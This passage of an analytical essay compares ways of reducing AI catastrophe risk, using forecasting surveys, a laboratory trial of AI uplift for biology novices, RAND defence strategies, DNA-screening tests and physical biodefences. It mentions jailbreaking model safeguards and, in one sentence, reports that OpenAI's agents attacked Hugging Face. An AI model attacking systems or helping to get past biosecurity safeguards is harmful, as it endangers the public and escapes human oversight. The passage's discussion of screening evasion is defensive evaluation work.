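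Barnett and Scher also consider a strategy like Buterin's, which they call defensive acceleration. They are pessimistic because defence would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction, and some weapons, including biological ones, seem much easier to build than to stop. Deterrence would not work on suicidal terrorists. Yet they accept that the approach might avoid some risks. A measure can therefore be worth funding even if it would not make the world safe by itself.

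A moratorium could also give people time to work on problems that alignment would leave unsolved, such as how to treat AI systems that may have moral status. Companies have commercial reasons to make their products do what customers want, but few to work on these problems. Extra time may not help, however, because most people also show little interest in them, and an aligned superintelligence might handle them better.

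A campaign for a halt should be judged by how much it changes the chance of one. In another invented example, loss of control accounts for 6 points of risk, and an effective halt would remove 4 of them. Alignment spending that cuts the same risk by 5% removes 0.30 points. To match that for the same money, the campaign would have to raise the chance of an effective halt by 7.5 percentage points, leaving aside any effect on misuse or war. Much of the 4 points would also return if the halt ended before anyone had learned to align powerful systems, so alignment researchers would need to keep working during it.

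## What experts and forecasters expect each lever to achieve

The examples so far have used invented values for the share of risk that each lever removes. No experiment can supply real values, because nobody can observe the same world both with and without a screening law, for example. Researchers have asked experts and forecasters instead. Most of their surveys cover only how likely a disaster is, but a few collect conditional forecasts, which are probabilities that assume some policy or event has happened. The difference between the forecasts with and without a measure is an estimate of what the measure would achieve.

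*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, July 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, on the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% when they assumed that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, and fell back to 0.4% when they also assumed safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of DNA orders.

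### Safeguards and screening

Under the safeguards, a law required developers of frontier models to keep the models' weights (the numbers that training produces) private, and developers protected the models against jailbreaking (prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse). Under the screening requirement, major economies made companies that produce synthetic DNA and RNA check both their customers and their orders.

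Together the measures remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI adds to the risk, or about 89%. Jailbreak protection is a model safeguard and the other two measures are laws, so none of them is technical alignment work. The Institute's headline finding includes jailbreak protection and screening but leaves out the law keeping model weights private, which makes the result look more like an engineering success than it is. Jailbreak protection would achieve much less without that law, because retraining can undo a model's refusals.

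The Institute's summary gives a figure only for safeguards and screening combined. No single number would describe screening alone, because the two measures are partly substitutes. If each on its own would cut the risk by the same share, that share would have to be about 43%. The first measure adopted would then remove 0.54 points and the second only 0.31, so a government that passed a screening law after developers had installed good safeguards would get little more than half the benefit of passing it before.

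*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) describes a separate model that covers only screening. IFP, which campaigns for mandatory screening, built it with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande. In the model, an attacker may give up before ordering, find a company that does not screen, or get caught and perhaps try again. Raising the share of companies that screen from 10% to 20% achieves almost nothing, because the attacker can easily order from another company. The benefit grows quickly once coverage passes 50% to 60%, and IFP's target is 80%.

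If the model is right, screening has increasing returns over part of its range, whereas Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic rule implies diminishing returns. Raising coverage from 60% to 70% is worth far more than raising it from 10% to 20%. The survey's assumption that all major economies require screening is therefore a strong one. About 70% of the companies that make gene-length DNA are in China, the United States and the European Union, but only 25% are in the United States, so the effect of an American law would depend heavily on what companies elsewhere do. The model also assumes that attackers can't easily tell which companies screen. A public list of responsible suppliers could reward them, but it would also show attackers which companies to avoid.

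### How much help AI gives

The measures can remove 0.85 points only if AI helps novices a great deal, and experts have both overestimated and underestimated how much it helps.

The survey's participants underestimated how soon AI would pass tests of knowledge. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to TIME. Participants also considered a scenario in which AI matched a top team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about what has gone wrong in laboratory experiments. The median expert thought the annual risk would then be 1.5%, and most participants did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. By April 2025, the Institute and SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit, had found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it. Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that the risk became five times as high within months of the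 survey.

A later group of forecasters disagreed. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists at least four months after the virology result. Their median forecast for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the definition was slightly broader and included outbreaks that cost at least $1 trillion. The panel and most of the questions were different, so nobody necessarily changed their mind. But a test result may seem more alarming as a hypothesis than after it has happened and no epidemic has followed. The Institute told TIME that it planned to survey the original experts again, which would be a better check.

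The same forecasters overestimated uplift, meaning how much access to AI raises a person's success at a dangerous task. They were predicting the results of a laboratory trial in which AI gave novices no measurable advantage. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with AI would complete the three main tasks, compared with 12% of those with only the internet. Superforecasters expected 16% of the AI group to succeed, and virologists expected 40%. The actual figure was 5%, so the virologists, who knew the most about laboratory work, were furthest off. The groups were small, however, and the differences between them could be noise.

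After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their forecast of an outbreak, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The two panels gave similar estimates of the risk under strong uplift. When Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to suppose that half of novices succeeded at the laboratory tasks, the median estimate of the risk was 1.3%, almost the same as the 1.25% in the earlier study. At a success rate of 25%, it was 0.7%. But the forecasters expected a success rate of only 7% in a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If safeguards and screening always removed 89% of the risk that AI adds, they would reduce the risk by about 0.36 percentage points at a success rate of 25%, and by much less at the rates the forecasters expect this decade.

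Waiting to fund these measures would be risky because earlier forecasts of AI progress were badly wrong, and a screening law takes years to pass and put into practice.

### Laws that might never pass

The participants in the biosecurity study could assume that the laws were already in force. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), a RAND study, also examined whether such measures are feasible. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a survey in several rounds, see the group's anonymous answers and may revise their own. In January and February 2025, 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy assessed 11 categories of legal and policy measures that might encourage developers to reduce the probability of catastrophic harm.

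Romanosky and colleagues found that the two most promising categories were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. The least promising included mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors. The experts were unsure whether most categories were either desirable or feasible. Liability law was in neither group, so the findings give a legislator no strong reason to choose it or rule it out.

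By the last round, the experts had become more sceptical about the feasibility of most categories. Seeing others' doubts may have strengthened their own, and a new US administration took office during the survey. The experts thought Congress and federal agencies were unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years. Romanosky and colleagues therefore suggest focusing on steps that states, companies and non-profits can take without the federal government. They also recommend well-designed disclosure programmes and legal protection for researchers who look for dangerous flaws.

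A measure can get a low rating because it would achieve little or because it is unlikely to be adopted, and a funder should treat these cases differently. In a hypothetical example, a voluntary standard would remove 0.05 points of risk and has an 80% chance of adoption, while a mandatory one would remove 0.5 points and has a 10% chance. Their expected reductions in risk are similar, at 0.04 and 0.05 points. But a campaign for the voluntary standard might raise its chance only from 80% to 85%, which adds 0.0025 points, while raising the mandatory standard's chance from 10% to 12% would add 0.01, four times as much. Extra effort can therefore achieve more when spent on the measure that is less likely to be adopted, provided that effort can still improve its chances.

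The history of DNA screening is also a reason for caution about voluntary standards. According to IFP, two decades of promoting voluntary screening have not produced enough coverage. Screening costs companies money that their less careful competitors save, and the benefit goes mostly to the public. AI developers face a similar problem, though a voluntary agreement may be easier for them because there are far fewer at the frontier.

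More recent forecasts are less pessimistic about government restrictions on AI releases. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The chance was 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. This is compatible with the RAND panel's view, because one restriction by any of three governments is much easier to achieve than comprehensive federal law.

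Still, judgements about what is politically feasible go out of date quickly. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The order did not meet the terms of the forecast, because Anthropic had already released both models. But it did restrict access to AI, about sixteen months after the RAND experts had put government restrictions on actors among the least promising options.

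### What would remain after mitigation

The survey of 272 experts by Saeri and colleagues, also a Delphi study, asked how a whole package of "pragmatic mitigations" would change the chance of catastrophe by 2030. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which presents the results of the same survey, gives the pattern across all 24 risks. If governments and organisations simply continued their existing practices, 18 of the risks would have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With mitigations, five would remain above 10%:

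- dangerous capabilities in AI systems
- weapons and cyberattacks
- environmental harm
- inequality and unemployment
- the centralisation of power

Every one of the 24 would still be above 5%.

Misalignment falls below 10%, to 9%, while the centralisation of power stays above it. This fits the view that technical work can deal with faulty systems but not with the structure of an economy. One participant argued that power is especially hard to disperse because the companies that develop AI are often best placed to benefit from it, and doubted that technical measures alone could change this. MIT suggests that such problems may require competition policy, labour protections and international coordination as well as technical solutions.

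However, the survey can't show which lever the experts expected to reduce the risk. The instructions described the mitigations only as pragmatic, cost-effective efforts by organisations and governments. One expert might have pictured better alignment training and another strict licensing, and both could have lowered their estimate for misalignment by the same amount. The 10% threshold is also arbitrary, and misalignment misses it by only one percentage point.

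The probabilities are very high. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one would be 85%. The risks overlap, so the experts' estimates don't necessarily imply a total that high, but the figure for weapons and cyberattacks alone is 21%.

The 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute suggests much lower numbers. Its median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. If such an event occurs, the experts thought it had an even chance of happening by 2035. Multiplying the two gives about a 31% chance of such an event by 2035. That figure covers all AI causes together and uses a death threshold 20,000 times lower than MIT's.

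Part of the difference comes from definitions, because the MIT survey also counts intangible harms, such as the collapse of privacy or democratic norms. Another part may arise because MIT reports means and the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians. If eight experts out of ten say 1% and the other two say 60%, the mean is 12.8% and the median is 1%. A funder who takes M from one survey and L from the other could therefore get the ratio badly wrong, even if the experts in both held identical views.

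MIT also differs from RAND in concluding that voluntary action is not enough, because a developer that slows down for safety loses ground to its competitors. Its experts assigned the main responsibility for AI risks to governance bodies and the developers of general-purpose systems, while users and the public are the most vulnerable. The RAND experts preferred voluntary standards partly because mandatory ones seemed unattainable, so the measures most likely to work may well be the hardest to pass.

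### The value of slower progress

Chip controls and a halt both reduce risk partly by slowing AI down. In a 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people about worlds with slow and rapid AI progress. The survey was the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the slow world, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid world, it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. In the survey, a catastrophe means that over a tenth of the world's population dies within five years.

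| AI progress up to 2030 | AI catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | AI's share of all catastrophic risk this century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | About 30% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% | About 67% |

The median expert's answers for the two worlds differ by 8 percentage points by 2100. If chip controls lowered the chance of rapid progress from 50% to 45% (an invented effect), a simple calculation would put their benefit at 0.4 points, or 5% of that difference.

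Forecasts of AI risk conditional on slow progress probably overstate how much chip controls would reduce that risk, because worlds where progress is slow may also differ in other ways. If advanced AI turns out to be very hard to build, progress will be slow for everyone and could stay slow for decades. A chip control slows only the developers it reaches, may add to the rivalry between states, and may stop working when the target country learns to make its own chips.

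The forecasters' reasoning supports some benefit from delay. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving policy and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a catastrophe on this scale, and a delay is worth less if governments ignore those warnings.

In these forecasts, rapid AI progress also raises the structural risk that more large economies become authoritarian. The Economist Intelligence Unit's index currently classes two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian, and the median expert expects about the same number in 2040. If AI progress is rapid, however, the forecast chance that at least two of the other eight will also be authoritarian by then is roughly 25%. Better alignment would not obviously reduce this risk, because a surveillance system that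 does what a government wants is already aligned with its user.

For smaller disasters, those that kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, forecasters most often mentioned cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. Deliberate use of AI as a weapon ranked lower, alongside transport accidents. These forecasts also don't support prioritizing biosecurity, but the ranking may not hold for catastrophes, because a pathogen can spread across the world, unlike most power grid failures.

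An earlier exercise looked at hardware policies more directly. In 2023 the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gathered about 20 forecasters and specialists for two days to find the US policies that would most reduce existential risk from misaligned AI. They began with four scenarios for 2030, differing in how fast AI advanced and how far companies and countries cooperated. They identified developments that would lead towards each scenario, chose about 20 of the most important, and wrote forecasting questions about policies that might affect them.

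The participants estimated a 51% or 68% chance, depending on the hardware policy, that more than ten actors would be at the forefront of AI in 2030. An actor counted as being at the forefront if its training run used at least about a tenth of the computing power behind the first transformative AI system.

The 17-point gap is uncertain because only five or six people answered a typical question, so one person's change of mind could move the median noticeably. Metaculus describes the forecasts as having "low to moderate resilience". The number of actors is also an uncertain guide to risk. Having fewer leading developers leaves fewer places where a dangerous system could appear and makes an agreement between them easier, but it may also leave no aligned rival to stop a hostile system.

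### How forecasters would spend the money

Asking people to divide a budget avoids some of these difficulties, because their answers should reflect both how large each risk is and how far money would reduce it. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent several months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. In surveys before and after the tournament, they divided three budgets among risks: an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world that was not yet spending anything on catastrophic risks.

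Rose Hadshar reports, in an account written with the Forecasting Research Institute, that AI received the largest share of the $50 billion in every case except one. After the tournament, superforecasters gave the most to nuclear risk and the second most to AI.

They had also judged nuclear weapons more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100, with median probabilities of 4% and 2.13%. Hadshar suggests they thought AI was underfunded, so the next dollar should go to AI even though nuclear risk should receive more in total. Cotton-Barratt draws the same distinction between the first miner and the next ten.

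Another possible explanation is that the questions were worded differently. The $10,000 was for avoiding existential risk, while the $50 billion was for avoiding catastrophic risk. The superforecasters put the probability of human extinction from AI at 0.38%, well above their 0.074% for nuclear weapons. They may have funded whichever danger they thought was larger under each question's definition.

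In either case, the participants chose among risks, not levers. A dollar for AI could pay for alignment research, a campaign for chip controls or the drafting of a liability law. Someone who thought alignment was hopeless and regulation was promising could give AI the largest share for that reason. The tournament results show support for spending on AI risk, even among people who think the risk is low, but they give no evidence about how to spend the money.

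A later survey of the tournament's participants helps relate the 100,000-death epidemic in the biosecurity study to an AI catastrophe. The superforecasters' median estimate was a 0.8% chance that engineered pathogens would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100. Spread evenly over the years, that is about 0.01% a year, roughly a thirtieth of the 0.3% annual risk of an epidemic killing 100,000 people. If the same ratio applied to the extra epidemics that AI makes possible, safeguards and screening would reduce the annual risk of catastrophe by about 0.03 percentage points, compared with 0.85 points for the risk of a 100,000-death epidemic.

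This conversion is crude because it combines two panels that answered more than two years apart. The true figure could also be lower, because novices who make influenza with a chatbot's help may be less likely than a skilled group to cause the very worst outcomes. Still, 0.03 points a year comes to about 0.3 points over a decade, similar to what the alignment programme removed in the invented examples. Two fairly ordinary policies might therefore reduce risk by that much, though this depends on strong AI uplift, which has yet to appear in the laboratory.

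### Small panels and different thresholds

The surveys differ in almost everything that affects a comparison.

| Survey | Panel | When they answered | Outcome | What the answers compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | 169 experts and superforecasters | June to October 2022 | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years, or fewer than 5,000 people survive | Different risks |
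| Metaculus workshop | About 20, with five or six per question | 2023 | More than ten actors at the forefront of AI | Hardware policies |
| Biosecurity study | 46 experts, 22 superforecasters | December 2024 to February 2025 | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | AI uplift with and without safeguards and screening |
| RAND Delphi | 24 experts | January and February 2025 | Catastrophic harm from AI | 11 categories of law and policy |
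| MIT Delphi | 272 experts | Late 2025 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible harm | Existing practice and unspecified mitigations |
| LEAP, ninth wave | Experts, superforecasters and the public | May and June 2026 | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | Slow and rapid AI progress |

None of these outcomes is the same as an AI catastrophe. LEAP's definition comes closest, but it leaves out a future in which people survive but permanently lose control. Surveys that count only deaths therefore understate the value of measures against gradual disempowerment, including institutional redesign.

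The choice of forecasting panel can reverse a recommendation. In the 2022 tournament, AI specialists put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, almost six times the superforecasters' 2.13%. Suppose that L, the risk from loss of control, is all of this AI risk, and that M is the superforecasters' 0.8% for engineered pathogens. Suppose also that biosecurity removes more risk than alignment work whenever M/L is above 0.2, as in the first invented example. M/L is 0.38 with the superforecasters' value for L, so the money goes to biosecurity, but 0.07 with the specialists' value, so it goes to alignment.

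Nobody yet knows which group is right. Superforecasters have a good record, but mostly on political and economic questions that resolve within a year or two. Specialists know the technology better, but people who already worry about AI may be more likely to specialise in its dangers. The tournament's organisers tried to reward accuracy on distant questions by measuring how well participants predicted one another's forecasts. Those who did this best tended to give lower risks. The median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 12% among all specialists and 3% among those in the top fifth, though there were only five of them. The method also favours people who know how their colleagues think, and Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small community who have discussed these questions at length.

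All the panels answered before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and before the rush to patch software in autumn 2026. The attack might have raised their estimates of the likelihood of loss of control, and both events might have changed their views about which laws could pass. The older surveys have a more basic problem, because some of the AI systems they treated as hypothetical now exist.

A better survey would ask one panel about every lever, using a single definition of catastrophe. Participants would estimate the risk with no extra spending, then with an extra $100 million spent on alignment research, DNA screening, a campaign on chip controls or work on liability law. They would separately estimate how likely each programme was to be carried out and how much it would achieve if it were. They would also forecast results due within a year, such as the outcome of a laboratory trial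 or the number of DNA companies that screen, so that later readers could give more weight to the participants who got those right.

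## Trials and tests of biological defences

Biosecurity hardening can reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe only to the extent that AI makes biological attacks more likely or more deadly. In the summer of 2025, the non-profit Active Site measured in a laboratory how much AI helps a novice, which the forecasters had to guess.

### How much AI helps novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone in a fully equipped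 laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, with no instructions beyond safety training and a short course on using AI. Three core tasks served as a proxy for building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. Both figures were well below the forecasts of 27% and 12%. According to Parry and colleagues, the 15 people who had predicted the trial best were less worried about a large outbreak from the start. After learning the results, they lowered their median estimate of the risk for 2028 from 0.18% to 0.10%, while the median for the whole panel fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

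The AI group did lead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In that group, 69% of members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

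The range is wide because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

Combining these results gives a rough estimate of the risk AI adds. Parry and colleagues' forecasters thought that if the success rate of novices with AI rose from 5% to 25%, the annual risk of an outbreak would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%, or 0.02 percentage points for each extra point of success. Hong and colleagues' central estimate is that AI multiplied success on the three core tasks by 1.32, which would raise a 6.6% success rate to 8.7% and add about 0.04 points of risk a year. At the top of their range, a factor of 2.35, AI would add about 0.18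 points. Both figures are far below those in the survey where AI added 0.95 points and safeguards and screening removed 0.85. Those defences would therefore reduce risk by much less for novices with mid-2025 models.

### Newer models and other trials

The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and their mistakes partly explain why they helped so little. One of the trial's researchers notes in a post for METR (2026) that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A common explanation for the gap between such test scores and the trial's results is tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation.

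But a reanalysis by the non-profit SecureBio and RAND, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans), found another cause, which was that the models often gave incorrect advice, including recommending the wrong materials. It also reports that 2026 models are more accurate. Better models won't improve a novice's manual skills, but they remove the barrier of bad advice. The forecasters expected only 7% of novices with AI to succeed in a 2026 repeat, and that figure may therefore be too low.

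The trial could also have underestimated the danger because the participants weren't skilled users of AI. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work for a model to examine. On the other hand, the researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members develop the models, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but funders had no authority over its design.

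Studies of computer work have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 57 novices answered biology questions or completed coding tasks. AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate, according to a comparison of such studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing these estimates directly with laboratory results. As the Active Site trial shows, someone who can answer a question about an experiment may not be able to carry it out.

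Before releasing the model Beam in November 2026, its developers ran a small trial in which novices had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, using either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift, but also says that the study was not statistically significant. Because the trial compared one model with another, even a larger version would mainly show whether Beam adds to the help already available, and could not show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

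*How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) cites Anthropic's disclosure of five cases in which users hid their countries while asking its model Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. These cases do not show whether the users intended an attack or could have carried one out.

### Trained attackers

Richard Moulange, a biosecurity specialist at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argues in an interview with 80,000 Hours that most trials are wrong to focus on novices. He thinks AI gives the most help to attackers of intermediate skill, such as people with a doctorate in biology or moderately capable groups, because novices tend to fail even with help and the most capable state programmes can already do a great deal without it. He suspects that researchers concentrate on novices partly because undergraduates are cheap and easy to recruit.

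An S-shaped curve makes the argument precise. Suppose that an attacker's chance of success is

1/(1 + e^(−x))

where x measures skill relative to the difficulty of the task, and that AI adds 1 to everyone's x. The values of x in the table are invented.

| Attacker | x without AI | Success without AI | Success with AI | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | −5 | 0.7% | 1.8% | 1.1 |
| Trained biologist | −0.5 | 38% | 62% | 24 |
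| Advanced state programme | 4 | 98.2% | 99.3% | 1.1 |

The same help adds about 22 times as much risk per attempt when given to a trained biologist as when given to a novice. Novices would still account for more of the added risk if they made more than about 22 attempts for each one by a trained biologist. So Moulange's conclusion depends on how many people of each kind want to cause a pandemic, and much of the evidence on that is secret.

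His evidence that trained people benefit comes mainly from Anthropic's tests. Biologists with doctorates gained little from a model released in early 2025, did considerably better with Claude Opus 4, and came close to the company's danger threshold with Opus 4.5 at the end of that year. He acknowledges that the samples were small, and planning an attack is easier than carrying it out. He put the chance of an AI-enabled viral pandemic in 2026 at 1% to 2%, several times the 0.3% chance the forecasters gave to a large human-caused outbreak of any kind in 2028.

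If Moulange is right, defences that don't depend on identifying the attacker, such as masks and clean air, become more useful relative to those that do. A trained biologist may have a legitimate job, a laboratory and an account with a DNA supplier. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that insiders can bypass verification and monitoring, which makes safeguards on AI models less effective too.

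### RAND's nine strategies

A RAND report from August 2026 matches defences to types of attacker. It covers only attacks at least about ten times as bad as Covid-19 and focuses on preventing a release rather than limiting the harm afterwards. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) explains that RAND sorted attackers into six profiles, from a poorly resourced individual or small group to a state with scientific capabilities close to those of the United States. A lack of information or materials may stop lone attackers. States are hard to block but easier to deter, while ideologically driven groups are fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter.

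RAND proposes nine overlapping strategies. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, they work by managing access to information, disrupting access to materials, detecting signs of misuse and deterring attackers. One idea is to pool warning signs from AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies, because a pattern may be visible only in combination. Another is to let only legitimate scientists use the biological data most open to misuse, although this could slow useful research.

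Restricting data and specialised software matters because safeguards on chatbots don't cover them. Stewart's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* reports that only 3% of AI tools for biological design had any safety measures in 2025. An investigation by RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience rated 13 of these tools as high-risk. Eight of the 13 were open-source, so nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded.

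The RAND strategies are a design for a defence system, and they don't include estimates of how much risk each one would remove. The hardest would take more than four years to build, and several would be weaker if the United States acted alone. The report's lead author, Steph Guerra, told Axios that AI has not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology. In August, scientists published work showing that AI can design working viruses that infect bacteria, but this took an elite team with a well-equipped laboratory. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, writes that AI cannot yet design viruses that infect humans. If that remains true for four years, there is time for the slower strategies, but nobody knows whether it will.

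### Testing DNA order screening

Most companies that sell synthetic DNA belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a voluntary group whose members agree to check both orders and customers. Staff review the orders that the screening software flags, and Stewart notes that many of these are false alarms, which are expensive to check.

Researchers have tested DNA suppliers' screening both by placing orders and by testing the software. In 2023 an MIT team placed test orders for fragments of a pandemic influenza virus with 38 suppliers, and 36 filled them. The orders tested the whole screening process, including the software, the staff and the checks on customers, and it clearly failed.

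In 2025 a team led by Microsoft tested the software alone. The researchers used AI to design altered versions of known harmful proteins and checked whether screening tools would recognise the DNA that encodes them. The tools missed many of the designs. After developers updated the tools, they caught about 97% of the designs that seemed most likely to work. The researchers never made the proteins, so they could only predict which would be harmful. Moulange considers the study a serious warning. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, points out that the study involved changing a single protein, and that redesigning a whole genome without breaking any of its proteins would be harder.

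The software study is fairly encouraging because the developers fixed most of the problem once they knew about it. But an update protects only the companies that install it and act on its alerts. As an invented example, suppose that 70% of suppliers screen, that the software flags 97% of dangerous orders, and that staff stop 90% of the flagged ones. An attacker who picks a supplier at random is then caught

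0.70 × 0.97 × 0.90 = 61%

of the time. Perfect software would raise this to 63%, while raising the share of suppliers that screen to 90% would raise it to 79%. At this point a law that made everyone screen would achieve far more than better software, although new AI design tools could change that. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that fixed lists of dangerous sequences will not be enough once novel organisms are relatively easy to design.

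As of autumn 2026, the United States had no law requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders. Presidents Biden and Trump issued executive orders that made federal research funding conditional on buying from suppliers that screen. According to the Belfer Center at Harvard, these rules have improved screening for federally funded research but do not bind all private suppliers. In June 2026 the heads of all the leading AI companies endorsed an approach to screening, and members of Congress have proposed similar legislation. Guerra wants a screening law to cover machines that make DNA in a customer's own laboratory as well as mail-order suppliers. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, also argues that voluntary safeguards are not enough, and calls for clear triggers for action before a crisis.

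Support from the AI companies makes a campaign for the law more likely to succeed. But with that support, the law might pass without another donor's help, in which case an extra grant would add little.

### Detecting an outbreak early

Public health systems often notice a new disease only after it has begun to spread. Metagenomic sequencing could shorten the delay by reading the genetic material in a sample without searching for one particular pathogen. The UK Health Security Agency's mSCAPE programme uses this method to detect and track emerging pathogens. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* presents the approach as relevant to such viruses, although the programme was not set up to find them.

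Earlier detection is valuable because epidemics grow exponentially. If infections double every three days, finding the outbreak two weeks earlier means that about 25 times fewer people are infected when the response begins:

2^(14/3) ≈ 25

The benefit is larger still for a disease that spreads before it causes symptoms. Moulange cites HIV, which circulated for decades before anyone noticed it. Routine sequencing might detect such a disease, which would be missed by a system that relies on sick people arriving at hospital.

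Detection prevents infections only if people act on the warning. Without tests, masks or a plan for quarantine, the two weeks of warning would not change the size of the epidemic. Detection and stockpiles are therefore complements, like chip controls and alignment research. Participants at a biosecurity workshop held by CGSR (2026), a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, concluded that the technologies for a robust defence are largely available but do not yet form one system.

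Guerra hopes that detection will also prevent attacks. The threat of punishment may deter an attacker who expects investigators to trace the pathogen, and one who expects a quick response may decide that the attack would achieve too little. She adds that governments have to demonstrate this ability in public, for example by containing natural outbreaks quickly. The threat of punishment works better against states than against people who are willing to die.

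### Masks, clean air and ultraviolet light

Physical defences block a pathogen before it reaches the body, so they can work even when nobody knows in advance what the pathogen is. *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025), written for RAND, examines such preparedness measures.

The equipment performs well in tests. An N95 respirator has to stop at least 95% of test particles, and a HEPA air filter has to stop 99.97%. Far-ultraviolet lamps emit light that kills microbes in the air but barely penetrates human skin. In a 2022 experiment in a room-sized chamber, they reduced the level of airborne bacteria by about 98%. None of these figures measures how much the equipment would slow an epidemic.

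For respirators, the time people spend wearing them makes the biggest difference. If w is the share of the exposure during which someone wears a respirator and e is the share of particles it stops, the dose that remains is

1 − w × e

If a respirator blocks 95% of the dose while it is worn, and someone wears it for 80% of the exposure, they still inhale 24% of the dose they would have inhaled without it. A perfect filter would reduce this only to 20%, but wearing the same respirator for 95% of the exposure would reduce it to about 10%. A poor seal around the face reduces the share blocked, so training and fitting may be worth more than a better filter.

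Air cleaning has a similar limit. In a well-mixed room, the concentration of a virus is roughly inversely proportional to the rate at which clean air replaces the room's air. If ventilation replaces the air twice an hour and filters add the equivalent of six more changes, the concentration falls to a quarter. That matches Buterin's guess that cleaner air could cut transmission fourfold. But if only half of all transmission happens in rooms with these filters, total transmission falls by at most 37.5%. A fourfold cut in total transmission would require filters or lamps in almost every shared indoor space, and even then people standing close together could infect each other before the air was cleaned.

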